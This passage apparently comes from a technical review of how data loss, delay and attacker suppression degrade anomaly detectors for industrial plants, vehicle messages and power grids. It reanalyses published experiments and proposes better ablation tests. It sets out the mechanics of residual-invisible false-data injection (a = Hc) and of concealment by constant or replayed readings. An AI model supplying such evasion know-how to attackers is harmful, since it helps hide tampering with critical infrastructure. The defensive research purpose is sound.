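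A timer that went off every 60 steps, whatever the state of the plant, would have the same false-alarm rate. It would catch every attack lasting at least 60 steps, with an average delay of 30 steps and a reliability of 0.983. On SWaT, the degraded detector had a delay of 26 steps and a reliability of 0.984. The 44-step delay on HAI is longer than a timer's would be, so constant alarms can't fully explain the result there. Still, such a timer would be in alarm for 17% of normal time, and the study doesn't report this share for the detector. Without that figure, or a result at a reset threshold, the two extra detections on BATADAL are weak evidence that degradation helps.

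The degradation was also milder than an outage. Only the twin's inputs were late or incomplete, and the detector still compared predictions with intact readings. When a level sensor fails, the reading needed for that comparison is missing too. The study used a single delay of ten steps and didn't separate the effect of late inputs from that of missing ones, so its result covers only one level of degradation.

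### Checklist for judging a published ablation

- Did the authors keep the trained detector or train a new one? Only the first predicts what happens when a signal drops out.
- Which inputs disappeared together, and could one fault or one blocked link remove exactly those?
- What did the detector receive in their place, and did a second fill value give the same answer?
- Does the split follow time, with each attack entirely on one side of it?
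- Are recall and the false-positive rate there for complete data, for the old threshold and for a reset one? An F1 alone can't separate missed attacks from false alarms.
- Did the reset threshold come from normal data? If it came from the test labels, treat the score as an upper limit.
- Which attacks did the detector catch before the removal and miss after it?
- Did the authors use point adjustment, or credit one long alarm with several attacks?
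- Would a random detector, or one that is always in alarm, do about as well on the same score?
- Did the outages vary in length and start time, and did some fall in normal operation?
- How many seeds and sets of signals did the authors run, and did they report all of them? The intervals should come from resampling attacks or blocks of time.
- Are the raw counts of hits, misses and false alarms available? Only 59 of the 609 papers in *SoK* gave them, but with those four numbers, counting correct silences, a reader can work out most of the scores that the authors left out.

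## Comparing accidental loss with loss chosen by an attacker

An attacker who removes data can choose which signal goes missing, when, and sometimes what the detector receives instead. Few studies have tested the same detectors under both accidental and deliberate loss. Sedar and Kalalas did so for messages between vehicles, but their experiments on the two kinds of loss also differ in other ways.

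### Vehicle messages and two detectors

Connected cars broadcast their position and speed at regular intervals so that nearby cars can avoid collisions. Authentication shows that a message came from a legitimate sender, but not that its contents are true. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) introduced the first public dataset for comparing methods of detecting false messages that other researchers can extend. Sedar and Kalalas took five attacks from a 2020 extension of it. In three, a car reports a false position that is constant, random or a fixed distance from the true one. In the fourth, it reports random speeds, and in the fifth, it sends correct messages late.

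Sedar and Kalalas used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent neural network as a detector. The network processes messages in order and retains a memory of earlier ones. At each step, it takes a window of messages and its own earlier decisions as input, then labels the traffic as normal or as an attack. The reward is larger for catching an attack than for passing a normal message, and the penalty is larger for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm.

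They compared the recurrent detector with XGBoost, which received the same windows as single rows of numbers and classified each one separately. They set XGBoost's threshold to favour recall because the recurrent detector's rewards also favoured recall.

Both detectors went through three scenarios:

- **Natural gaps.** Between 1% and 20% of values go missing, with nobody exploiting the loss.
- **Evasion through natural gaps.** The same kinds of gap occur, and an attacker puts false values in them.
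- **Suppression.** The data start complete, and the attacker removes values and substitutes others.

### Random gaps and structured gaps

This table gives F1 with 20% of values missing, with the recurrent detector's score first and XGBoost's second.

| Attack | Complete data | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.93 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| Constant offset | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.70 |
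| Random position | 0.97 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.74 |
| Random speed | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.41 | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.51 |

Sedar and Kalalas give the recurrent detector's F1 for constant position under MCAR as 0.88 in one passage and 0.58 in their results table. The 0.58 must be correct, because they later describe a fall from 0.98 to 0.58. Under natural gaps, the recurrent detector outperformed XGBoost for three of the five attacks, although they conclude that it did so consistently. For random speed, XGBoost did slightly better under MCAR and MNAR and much better under MAR.

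Completely random gaps (MCAR) reduced both detectors' performance the most. Sedar and Kalalas suggest that the recurrent detector can use the structure of MAR and MNAR gaps, whereas random gaps break up the sequence. But XGBoost, which has no memory between windows, also did worst under MCAR, so recurrence can't be the whole explanation.

How the gaps are spread may matter more. If a window holds ten messages with six features each and 20% of values disappear independently, only about one window in 650,000 will be complete. If the same number of gaps falls mostly in one or two features, or mostly at certain times, many windows lose little or nothing. Sedar and Kalalas don't report how many windows each pattern affected. Independent loss is also harsher than switching off a few randomly chosen sensors, which leaves the other channels intact.

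The small performance losses under MNAR are not evidence that the detectors can withstand an attacker. Under MNAR, a value's size affects its chance of going missing, but nobody chose the gaps to cause missed detections.

The constant-position scores under MCAR look like a tie, at 0.58 and 0.59, but the two detectors were failing in opposite ways. Their accuracies were 0.82 and 0.62. If E is the share of messages classified wrongly, the share that a detector correctly flags as attacks is

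F1 · E / (2 · (1 − F1))

The recurrent detector caught attacks amounting to 0.58 × 0.18 / 0.84, or about 12% of all messages. For XGBoost the figure is 0.59 × 0.38 / 0.82, or about 27%. Assuming that both faced the same test data, attacks must make up at least 27% of messages. They can't exceed about 30%, because the recurrent detector caught 12% and can't have missed more than the 18% of messages it got wrong.

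The recurrent detector caught fewer than half of the attack messages and raised few false alarms. XGBoost caught about 90% or more of the attack messages but also flagged around half of the normal traffic.

### False values hidden in natural gaps

In the evasion scenario, the attacker knows the averages and spread of normal traffic but not how the detector works internally. The attacker fills the gaps with values based on the normal average and shifts the features that already vary most. Sedar and Kalalas ran this test only on the random-speed attack. They report an "attack success rate", which this report calls the evasion rate.

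| Gaps | Detector | F1, ordinary gaps | F1, false values in gaps | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR, 1% | Recurrent | 0.95 | 0.83 | 72% |
| MCAR, 1% | XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.97 | 5% |
| MCAR, 20% | Recurrent | 0.77 | 0.88 | 58% |
| MCAR, 20% | XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.74 | 35% |
| MAR, 1% | Recurrent | 0.95 | 0.81 | 74% |
| MAR, 1% | XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.3% |
| MAR, 20% | Recurrent | 0.81 | 0.78 | 78% |
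| MAR, 20% | XGBoost | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.4% |

Across all gap patterns, the recurrent detector's evasion rate ranged from 58% to 78%, while its accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.93. XGBoost's evasion rate stayed under 1% with MAR gaps and rose to 35% with MCAR gaps. With MNAR gaps it averaged between 4% and 16%, but it varied so much between runs that these averages are unreliable.

Sedar and Kalalas calculate that XGBoost resists the attack 205 times better than the recurrent detector at 20% MAR, and they attribute the difference to the recurrent detector's dependence on sequence. This dependence may well contribute, because the recurrent detector reads its own earlier decisions, so one missed attack message could make it more likely to miss the next. Retraining it without those decisions as input would test this.

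The figure of 205 is much less reliable, because Sedar and Kalalas never define the evasion rate. For the recurrent detector, it can't be the share of all attack messages missed. With 20% MCAR gaps the reported rate is 58%, but an F1 of 0.88 requires a recall of at least 0.88/1.12, or 79%, so the detector missed at most 21% of attack messages. For XGBoost, the evasion rate does look like an overall miss rate. If 30% of messages are attacks, its accuracy of 0.86 and F1 of 0.74 imply that it missed about 34% of them, against a reported 34.6%. With 10% of values missing, the same calculation gives about 18%, against a reported 18.5%. Rounding makes these estimates uncertain by up to ten percentage points, but the agreement suggests that the two detectors' evasion rates may measure different things.

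F1 is therefore the safer comparison, and the results are mixed. XGBoost did better under attack with 1% of values missing and with MAR gaps. With 20% MCAR gaps, the recurrent detector had the higher F1, 0.88 against 0.74, even though its evasion rate was also higher.

The recurrent detector also scored higher with false values in those gaps (0.88) than with ordinary gaps (0.77). It is odd for an attack to improve detection. The most likely cause is the fill value used in ordinary gaps, which may have disrupted detection more than the attacker's values did. Sedar and Kalalas don't state what the fill value was, so readers can't tell how much of the drop in score from ordinary gaps came from the missing information and how much from the fill.

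Once the attacker has filled the gaps, neither detector has any missing values to handle. The evasion scenario therefore tests both detectors on falsified data, placed where the natural gaps were.

### Suppression that also falsifies

For suppression, Sedar and Kalalas again used only the random-speed attack and raised the "intensity" in steps:

| Intensity | Recurrent F1 | XGBoost F1 |
|---|---|---|
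| No suppression | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

They conclude from this that the recurrent detector degrades gradually while XGBoost collapses abruptly, and they recommend the recurrent detector for critical uses because its behaviour is easier to predict. A smooth decline does give operators some warning, but several features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the result to missing data.

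The attacker replaces each removed value with a number between 1.8 and 3.5 standard deviations below the feature's mean, plus some noise. In a normal distribution, fewer than 4% of readings fall more than 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. The detectors therefore lose real values and receive false, unusually low ones, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

It's also unclear what intensity measures. Sedar and Kalalas describe the attack with suppression rates of 1% to 20%, but report results for intensities of 0.1 to 0.5. If intensity is the share of values removed, the highest setting removes half of the data. Intensity may instead determine how far below the mean the substitute values lie, or it may affect both the share removed and the substitute values.

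The shape of XGBoost's curve fits the idea that the substitutes' position matters. A decision tree only checks whether a value is above or below a threshold. If an important split lies two standard deviations below the mean, moving a false value from 1.9 to 2.1 standard deviations below the mean changes the tree's answer, but moving it further to 3.5 has no additional effect. That would produce one sudden drop and then a flat line. Sedar and Kalalas propose instead that XGBoost loses its critical features at an intensity of about 0.2. But when they removed increasing amounts of random-speed data at random, XGBoost's F1 fell steadily, from 0.97 to 0.93, 0.88 and 0.80. The sudden drop therefore probably comes from the substitutes, not from a general tendency of trees to fail suddenly when data are missing.

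The recurrent detector's performance may also decline less smoothly than it appears to. The reported spread rises from ±0.01 to ±0.07 at the highest intensity, so some runs probably did much worse than the average. If each run drops suddenly but at a different intensity, the average will still decline gradually.

Sedar and Kalalas note that XGBoost flagged many normal messages, while the recurrent detector increasingly missed attacks. With attacks at 30% of messages, XGBoost's scores after they collapsed imply that it still caught nearly all attacks but flagged roughly one normal message in six. At the highest intensity, the recurrent detector missed about one attack message in nine and raised very few false alarms. An attacker trying to go unnoticed would therefore have done better against the recurrent detector, even though it had the higher F1.

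XGBoost's extra false alarms also mean that the experiment altered messages from honest cars. An attacker might do this to make operators stop trusting the detector, but would not need to do it only to hide a false speed. A test should score attacks with these two aims separately.

### Why neither detector is more robust overall

The ranking of the two detectors changes with the attack, the gap pattern and the error that matters most. The recurrent detector was ahead on delayed messages throughout, but XGBoost detected that attack poorly even with complete data, with an F1 of only 0.55. On random speed with natural gaps, XGBoost matched or beat the recurrent detector once a fifth of the values were missing. Random speed is the only attack in the evasion and suppression scenarios, and it is the one XGBoost detects best with complete data, so those results can't be applied to false positions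 or delayed messages.

Sedar and Kalalas's results don't support a firm comparison between accidents and attacks either. The recurrent detector's F1 was 0.77 with natural gaps and 0.93 under suppression, but this doesn't mean that accidents are worse than attacks, because the two tests differed in other ways. For natural gaps, Sedar and Kalalas put missing values throughout the dataset, so the detectors could learn from incomplete examples. In the suppression scenario, the data were complete until the attacker intervened, so the detectors had presumably trained on complete data. The fill values and the scale of loss also differed.

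A fairer experiment would keep the trained detector and the number of missing values fixed, and use four runs:

| Where the gaps fall | What the detector receives in them |
|---|---|
| Random | The plant's or vehicle's normal fill |
| Chosen by the attacker | The same normal fill |
| Random | The attacker's values |
| Chosen by the attacker | The attacker's values |

The difference between the top two rows shows how much worse detection gets when an attacker chooses which signals to remove. The difference between the first and third rows shows the effect of falsification alone. Detection in the last row can worsen by more than the sum of these two effects, because a false value may do most harm when the signal that would contradict it is missing.

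However, random gaps don't always represent accidental loss well, because faults can cluster around abnormal events, as they do in the oil wells. Gupta gives another example, a disruption in a fusion plasma, which produces heat and electromagnetic bursts that degrade the sensors just before the event itself. Unless the accidental-loss runs reproduce such clusters, the test will overstate the difference an attacker makes.

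### Selectively dropped traffic

In *ICS-Sniper*, Mitra, Liu and colleagues (forthcoming, 2027) tested whether detectors can detect an attacker dropping only a small, chosen part of an industrial plant's traffic. They used two testbeds modelled on the SWaT water plant, with the SCADA server in the cloud. They trained eight detectors on normal operation, some using network traffic and the others using logged process values.

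In five attack runs, no network-based detector raised an alert until the dropping had stopped, because these detectors run their checks only when a packet arrives. Even a detector that measures the interval between messages can't register a long interval until the next message arrives. The software needs its own clock to treat a silence as evidence while it lasts.

The process-based detectors did better. At least one raised an alert during the attack in three of the five runs, all on the testbed that logged readings every second. None did on the testbed that logged every ten seconds. Mitra and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective, but they required alerts from both kinds of detector during the attack, because a process alert alone doesn't tell operators that the fault lies in the network link. That standard is demanding but fair for diagnosis. A process alert would have been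 enough in those three runs to show that something was wrong.

A timer can raise an alarm when reports stop arriving, but it can also raise false alarms and miss attacks. Suppose a controller reports every five seconds and the network loses 1% of reports at random. An alarm set to go off after three missing reports in a row would do so by chance about once every two months. Real losses come in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent. The alarm would also miss an attacker who never drops three reports in a row. Mitra and colleagues expect it to be difficult to match such checks to each controller's schedule and to network conditions.

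A monitor can also keep a running score for each device. In a smart-grid test in *GeoShield* (2025), a compromised machine delayed several messages in quick succession, and its timeliness score fell. After that, it could delay only one message in 66 without being flagged. This made the attack much less useful, even though the monitor had not identified the attacker.

Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026), in *Poster*, compared detectors on a water-distribution testbed by type of attack, using a recall score for time series. A detector based on message timing scored 0.87 on denial of service but only 0.12 on loss of view. GeCo, which checks relationships between process values, scored 0.55 on denial of service and 0.77 on loss of view. These results agree with those of Mitra and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence about missing signals than the attack labels would lead a reader to expect, because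 the denial-of-service attacks included flooding, which adds packets, and the loss-of-view category included the physical breakdown of a pump.

Process-based checks can also fail. *A Bilevel Optimization Framework for Adversarial Control of Gas Pipeline Operations* (2025) reports that in a simulated gas pipeline with half of the measurements missing, the mismatch between measurements and model stayed below the alarm threshold at almost every step. The paper describes the choice of which measurements to drop as random in one place and optimised in another, so the result doesn't show whether an attacker's choice mattered.

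The amount of traffic lost does not reliably predict the effect of the loss. *From Balance to Breach* (2025) tested a simulated battery that helps to hold a power grid at 50 hertz. Dropping up to 70% of packets had little effect on the grid's frequency, and control became unpredictable only from 80%. Those losses were not timed to cause harm, whereas Mitra and colleagues disrupted a plant by dropping a few per cent of its packets at selected moments. The two systems are too different for a direct comparison, and the battery study measured control rather than detection. Still, a degradation curve built from random packet loss could make a plant look much safer than it is.

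### Old data that still arrive

Data can also arrive too late to be useful. *FlyBlind* (Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated drones that report to a ground station over a 5G network. When another subscriber's traffic competed for the same radio capacity, a drone's position reports reached the ground station about 12 seconds late, so the displayed position was wrong by tens of metres. The usual link checks still showed availability above 99.9% and delays of only tens of milliseconds.

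Sonaglio and colleagues tested link monitors, not learned detectors, but learned detectors face the same problem. An availability mask would mark all those late reports as present. A detector can recognise them only if it receives the measurement time as well as the value. A removal test that only blanks values will never expose this weakness, but testers can check for it by delaying one signal while leaving the others on time.

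Sonaglio and colleagues call the competing traffic benign if the subscriber sends it for its own purposes, and adversarial if the aim is to make the drone's data outdated. The packets may be identical in both cases, so the detector cannot infer intent from the delay alone. Kampourakis and colleagues don't attempt to separate the two causes. Their detector treats a persistent mismatch as a sign of attack and a brief one as probable degradation, so it would mistake a sensor left broken for a week for an attack.

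### Silence is rare in the benchmarks

Attackers can also silence one of a car's control units, which communicate over an internal network called the CAN bus, in what researchers call a suspension attack. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) describes this as one of three main types of attack on the bus, but its comparison of five detectors on seven datasets covers only the other two, in which the attacker sends false messages. The paper cites an earlier review in which 86% of the work dealt with injected messages.

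Sundfeldt, Widstam and colleagues (2025), working at the truck maker Scania, generated logs of a suspension attack in which one control unit falls silent for 200 seconds (*Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity*). They considered this synthetic attack close to a real one because its main feature is the absence of messages. However, they trained and tested their detectors only on the four other attacks they had generated.

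The labels may be one obstacle to including suspension attacks in a benchmark. Sundfeldt and colleagues label each message as normal or as part of an attack, and count a sequence as an attack if it contains at least one attack message. A suspension attack adds no messages, so every sequence recorded during one would count as normal. To include these attacks, a benchmark has to label periods of time instead of messages.

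Some detectors couldn't use those labels anyway. *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (Omar, 2026) describes a classifier that reads one Modbus packet at a time. It recognised most types of attack with recall above 94%, but found only 7.9% of replayed packets, which are copies of legitimate ones. Omar excluded delayed responses from the test because the classifier doesn't check timing and so can't distinguish a late packet from one that arrives on time. If a packet never arrives, the classifier has nothing to classify.

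## What removal shows about network data, physical data and single sensors

A detector that reads only packet headers can't check whether a reported voltage is plausible, and one that reads only voltages can't identify who is sending messages. Losing network data should therefore hide different attacks than losing physical data. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested this on a paired recording of both types of data, on real control traffic and on a simulated grid.

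### Both views of a smart grid

The paired recording covers normal operation and five kinds of attack: backdoors, password guessing, ransomware, remote shells and injected false data. Hoque and colleagues cut it into half-second windows and kept the 1,529 that contained both network and physical data. For each window they computed 22 physical features, such as the average and spread of the voltages, and 12 network features, such as the number of packets and of distinct senders. A random forest assigned each window to one of the six classes. They scored the forest by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the six classes' F1 scores.

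| Features | Test windows | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical only | Random sample | 0.77 |
| Network only | Random sample | 0.85 |
| Both | Random sample | 0.96 |
| Both | Contiguous blocks of time | 0.93 |
| Both | Later than the training data, eight splits | 0.88 |
| Both | Last quarter of each recording | 0.80 |

Each single-view score comes from a forest trained on only that view, so it doesn't show how the combined forest would perform if a view were missing. Random sampling also inflates the first three scores because it puts near-copies of the test windows into the training data. The combined forest's score fell to 0.88 when it classified later windows.

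Hoque and colleagues didn't test the single-view forests on later windows, so we don't know how much combining the views would help in service. Comparing the combined forest's 0.88 on later windows with the network forest's 0.85 would be unfair, because the network forest's score would probably fall on those windows too. Four other kinds of model that used both views lost between 0.05 and 0.12 on later windows. The gain of 0.11 from adding physical data might hold, or it might shrink if the physical features change more over time than the network features do.

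All these scores are upper limits, since each class came from its own recording and a forest may partly be classifying by recording. In one random split, the combined forest identified every window of injected false data, but those injections were crude. They pushed the variation in current readings within each window to about 11 standard deviations from normal.

### Blocked reports and changed values

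The real traffic uses IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC-104), a protocol that control centres use to exchange commands and measurements with substations. Hoque and colleagues divided the traffic into 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of which contained attacks. They took their features from packet headers, which show the type and timing of messages but not the reported values.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Attack windows | Recall |
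|---|---|---|---|
| Report blocking | Stops reports from arriving | 65 | 0.98 |
| Replay | Resends old messages | 105 | 0.87 |
| Man in the middle | Intercepts messages between two devices | 207 | 0.35 |
| Masquerade | Poses as a legitimate device | 148 | 0.32 |
| Value change | Alters reported values | 112 | 0.11 |

The false-positive rate was 2.4%, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift.

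The recall of 0.98 for blocked reports contrasts with the late alerts in the experiments by Mitra and colleagues, whose network-based detectors ran checks only when a packet arrived. A two-minute window ends whether or not any packets arrive, so its features can reflect a shortage. Waiting for the window to end could delay an alert by two minutes, and the result may not hold for an attacker who drops only a few per cent of packets.

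Windows also help detect replayed packets. Omar's classifier, which reads one packet at a time, missed most of them. A copied packet looks normal on its own, but extra copies can change the number and timing of packets in a window. The two results come from different datasets and count different things, so they support this explanation but don't prove it.

Hoque and colleagues argue that a detector that uses only headers cannot recover a changed value, because the value isn't in the headers. They also tried a model of command sequences, which measured how unusual each message type and its stated reason for transmission were. The attacks introduced almost no new combinations, and only the man-in-the-middle attack scored as more unusual than normal traffic.

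The argument is correct about the value itself, but altering a value can disturb the traffic in other ways. All three recalls for these attacks exceed the 2.4% false-positive rate, and two are more than ten times as high, so the header features must contain some trace of the attacks. An intruder who changes a value inside a compromised device, before it sends the message, might leave no such trace.

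### An injection that leaves the residual unchanged

Physical measurements can expose a changed value if it contradicts the others. A grid's control centre usually checks for contradictions by estimating the state of the whole grid from its meters. In the simplified linear model that Hoque and colleagues use first, the state x is a list of voltage angles at the buses, the points where power lines meet. The meter readings z are

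z = Hx + e

where the matrix H converts angles into expected readings and e is measurement noise. Because there are more readings than angles, the control centre calculates the best-fitting estimate x̂ by weighted least squares:

x̂ = Kz, with K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

The matrix W gives more weight to more precise meters. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those calculated from the estimate, and a large residual sets off an alarm.

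Now suppose an attacker who knows H adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is the shift that the attacker wants in the estimated state. Since KH = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH = I, the identity matrix, the new estimate is

K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate has moved by c but the residual is unchanged, so no alarm based on the residual can detect the shift.

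A grid with one unknown and two equally precise meters shows the effect. The first meter reads x and the second reads 2x. Readings of 1 and 2 give an estimate of 1 and residuals of zero. If an attacker changes only the second reading, to 3, the best estimate is 1.4 and the residuals are −0.4 and 0.2, which may set off an alarm. If the attacker changes both readings, to 1.5 and 3, the estimate is 1.5 and both residuals are zero.

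Removing a meter makes this easier for the attacker. Without the first meter, a reading of 3 from the second gives an estimate of 1.5 and no residual, so the crude change that was detectable with both meters is undetectable with one. In general, each missing meter deletes a row of H and leaves the attacker one fewer reading to match. When the remaining readings are independent and equal in number to the unknowns, every possible change has the form Hc. A removal test for this kind of detector should therefore include falsified values while meters are missing, because either problem may look harmless on its own.

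### The attacks each view misses

Hoque and colleagues then simulated a standard 14-bus test grid to find out which view detects which attack. A structural attack changed the message features but left the measurements consistent. A naive value attack changed measurements without making them agree, and a matched injection had the form a = Hc. They trained the detector on a mixture of all three attacks and set its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. These are the average recalls over 20 runs, with a last column that averages the three attacks:

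| View | Structural | Naive value | Matched injection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network features | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Physical residual | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

The actual false-positive rate was about 6%, so a recall of 0.06 or 0.07 is no better than chance.

Removing either the network view or the physical view lowers the average from 0.69 to 0.37, but the missed attacks differ. A grid operator would miss structural attacks without network data and naive value changes without physical data. The average also depends on how many examples of each attack the test contains. If structural attacks made up 5% of the examples, losing the network view would barely change overall recall, even though the detector would miss nearly all of them. After removing a view, a tester should first check which class of attack has become undetectable.

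This pattern follows partly from the design of the simulation, since Hoque and colleagues defined structural attacks as leaving the measurements consistent. They call the result a consistency check, not independent confirmation. Results from a physical testbed provide some support. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) ran several detectors on process values from a water-distribution rig, and the detectors caught only between 2% and 22% of attacks. One reason was that some attacks, such as network scanning, didn't target the physical process.

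Detection also depends on which features are computed from a view. In the 14-bus comparison, the physical view contained only the residuals. When Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on the meter readings themselves, it separated matched injections from normal operation with a macro-F1 of 0.95, presumably because the false readings, though consistent with one another, described unusual states of the grid. But the forest was easy to evade. In a version of the grid with some lines unmetered, a search for injections that it would misclassify cut its recall to 0.26.

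### Slow injections and patterns between buses

A matched injection can also show up in how the estimated state changes over time, or in how the angles at different buses relate. Hoque and colleagues compared two tests of this kind on a more realistic alternating-current model. The temporal test predicts the next estimate of one angle from its recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. The pattern test learns which combinations of estimated values occur in normal operation and measures how far the current combination is from them.

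They introduced false angles at different speeds, with 50 trials at each. These are the shares of trials detected:

| Injection speed, degrees per step | 14 buses, temporal | 14 buses, pattern | 118 buses, temporal | 118 buses, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The temporal test fails on slow injections because its trend forecast adapts to them. The pattern test depends on the size of the false angle, not how fast it changes, but it still missed about half of the slowest injections on the larger grid. An attacker who coordinates changes at several buses to resemble normal operation might also evade the pattern test. Hoque and colleagues did not test a fully adaptive version of that attack.

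Combining the two tests didn't always help. At the slowest speed on the 118-bus grid, the combined test detected 40% of the injections, while the pattern test alone detected 48%. The difference is only four trials, so it may be chance, but adding a weak test can also reduce detection by raising the threshold needed to keep the false alarm rate the same.

### Removing time or other sensors from a detector

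An earlier study, *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020), removed temporal and cross-sensor features from a detector directly. It tested four detectors against attackers who replace sensor readings to hide damage already under way. The attackers substituted a constant equal to the sensor's mean or median, random noise with the usual mean and spread, or a replay of normal readings. The most resistant detector was a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between normal and abnormal data. Its inputs were readings from three sensors in a simulation of SWaT, each taken at two moments 100 time steps apart.

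Erba and Tippenhauer retrained this classifier on fewer features and measured its recall again:

| Features | No substitution | Constant median | Random noise | Replay of all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, two moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Three sensors, one moment | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| One sensor, two moments | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original attacks, the reduced versions did at least as well as the full classifier, with an F1 of 0.99 against 0.98. An ablation tested only on these attacks would have suggested that the temporal and cross-sensor features were redundant. Those features helped only when the test included attacks disguised by plausible readings. The tests used three simulated sensors and one type of classifier, so they can't show how many features a larger plant needs.

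These results are hard to apply to outages because Erba and Tippenhauer substituted readings only during attacks. The full classifier's recall of 1.00 may therefore partly reflect a reaction to frozen values. That reaction is useful when an intruder has frozen the readings. But software that fills gaps with the median would produce the same frozen values during an ordinary fault, and the classifier might raise an alarm for the whole outage. Testing this would require making the same substitutions during normal operation.

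The other three detectors missed most or all of the hidden attacks when constants replaced the readings. One predicted each reading of a single pressure sensor from the previous 20. Its recall fell from 0.28 to zero because a constant is easy to predict, so the prediction error stayed small.

Another detector used rules learned from 43 channels of a simulated water network, such as what should happen after a pump changes state. When every channel was held constant, no pump appeared to change state, so the detector stopped checking many of its rules and recall fell from 0.47 to 0.0005. When only some channels were held constant, recall was 0.44 with two, 0.37 with three and 0.01 with four, so a test that stopped at three would have made the detector look fairly robust. Mean filling also makes a missing channel constant, so losing those four channels during an attack could have much the same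 effect.

Erba and Tippenhauer rebuilt two of the four detectors because the original code wasn't available, and they couldn't reproduce the rule-based detector's published results on SWaT. A later version of the study, *Assessing Model-Free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022), covers six detectors.

### Simple checks on one sensor at a time

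Although detectors that compare sensors resisted more of these substitutions, detectors that read each sensor separately can do very well on the standard benchmarks. Wolsing and colleagues built four:

- A range check raises an alarm when a value is too high or too low.
- A rate check looks for values that rise or fall too fast.
- A duration check looks for values that stay unchanged for too long or too short a time.
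- A frequency check counts how often each value occurs in a fixed period.

Each check learns its limits from normal operation and widens them by half the learned range on each side. The duration and frequency checks apply only to signals with at most ten different values, such as the state of a valve.

Together, the four checks detected 27 of SWaT's 36 attacks. On their own, the range check found 23 and the rate check found 25. For twelve complex detectors, many of them neural networks, the original papers report an average of 25 attacks found and a best result of 32. On WADI and HAI, the simple checks found 64% and 86% of attacks, more than any of the three complex detectors that Wolsing and colleagues ran for comparison.

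The SWaT comparison has limits. Wolsing and colleagues excluded seven of the 51 channels because their behaviour had changed since training, and the published detectors didn't all have the same false-alarm rate. The combined checks raised 23 false alarms in four days of test data. Still, the result is strong evidence that detecting many SWaT attacks doesn't require a model of how sensors relate to one another.

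This helps explain why Erba and Tippenhauer's findings can look so different. Many benchmark attacks push a reading outside its normal range or make it jump. An intruder who reports average values stays within the normal range and may also avoid a jump. The duration check might catch a valve that never moves, but it doesn't apply to a continuously varying tank level. If removing cross-sensor features has no effect on SWaT scores, that may be because the recorded attacks are obvious, and a detector might still need those features to catch a more careful intruder.

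Separate checks also fail more predictably in an outage than an autoencoder, in which one bad input can alter the error in every other channel. If the software switches off the check for a missing sensor, the other checks continue unchanged. The plant loses the ability to detect only those attacks that no other check can detect, and a tester can identify these attacks from the alarm records without rerunning the detectors.

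Later work has mostly supported the case for simple methods. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, a doctoral dissertation (Wolsing, 2026), finds little justification for the field's focus on complex detectors. It also reports that combining several detectors can improve detection and reduce false alarms. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a test, also at RWTH Aachen University, of a detector based on a large language model. The detector raised alarms almost constantly on most individual parts of the SWaT process, though one such failure doesn't rule out other designs that use language models.

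### Finding the manipulated sensor

When a single-sensor check raises an alarm, operators know which reading caused it. Wolsing and colleagues found that the alarm came from the attacked device in 21 of the 25 SWaT attacks that the rate check detected. A detector that combines all readings into one score needs an extra step, called attribution, to estimate how much each input contributed to the alarm.

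In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested how often attribution finds the manipulated sensor or actuator, using 156 manipulations from SWaT, WADI and a simulated chemical plant. The simplest method ranks channels by how much each reading differs from the detector's prediction when the alarm starts. Among the five detectors tested, this method ranked the manipulated channel first most often with a convolutional neural network, in 39% of detected cases, and placed it in the top ten in 68%. With a gated recurrent network, it ranked the channel first in 30% of detected cases and in the top ten in 72%. Earlier work reported success for eight of ten SWaT attacks but tested far fewer cases.

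Timing explains some of the errors. In one SWaT attack, an intruder changed the reading of the chemical sensor AIT504. The prediction error for that sensor was too small to set off the alarm, which began more than 100 seconds later. By then, other parts of the plant had reacted, and several sensors the intruder had not altered had unusual readings. When an alarm is immediate, the detector's input still consists mostly of readings from before the attack, which causes a different problem.

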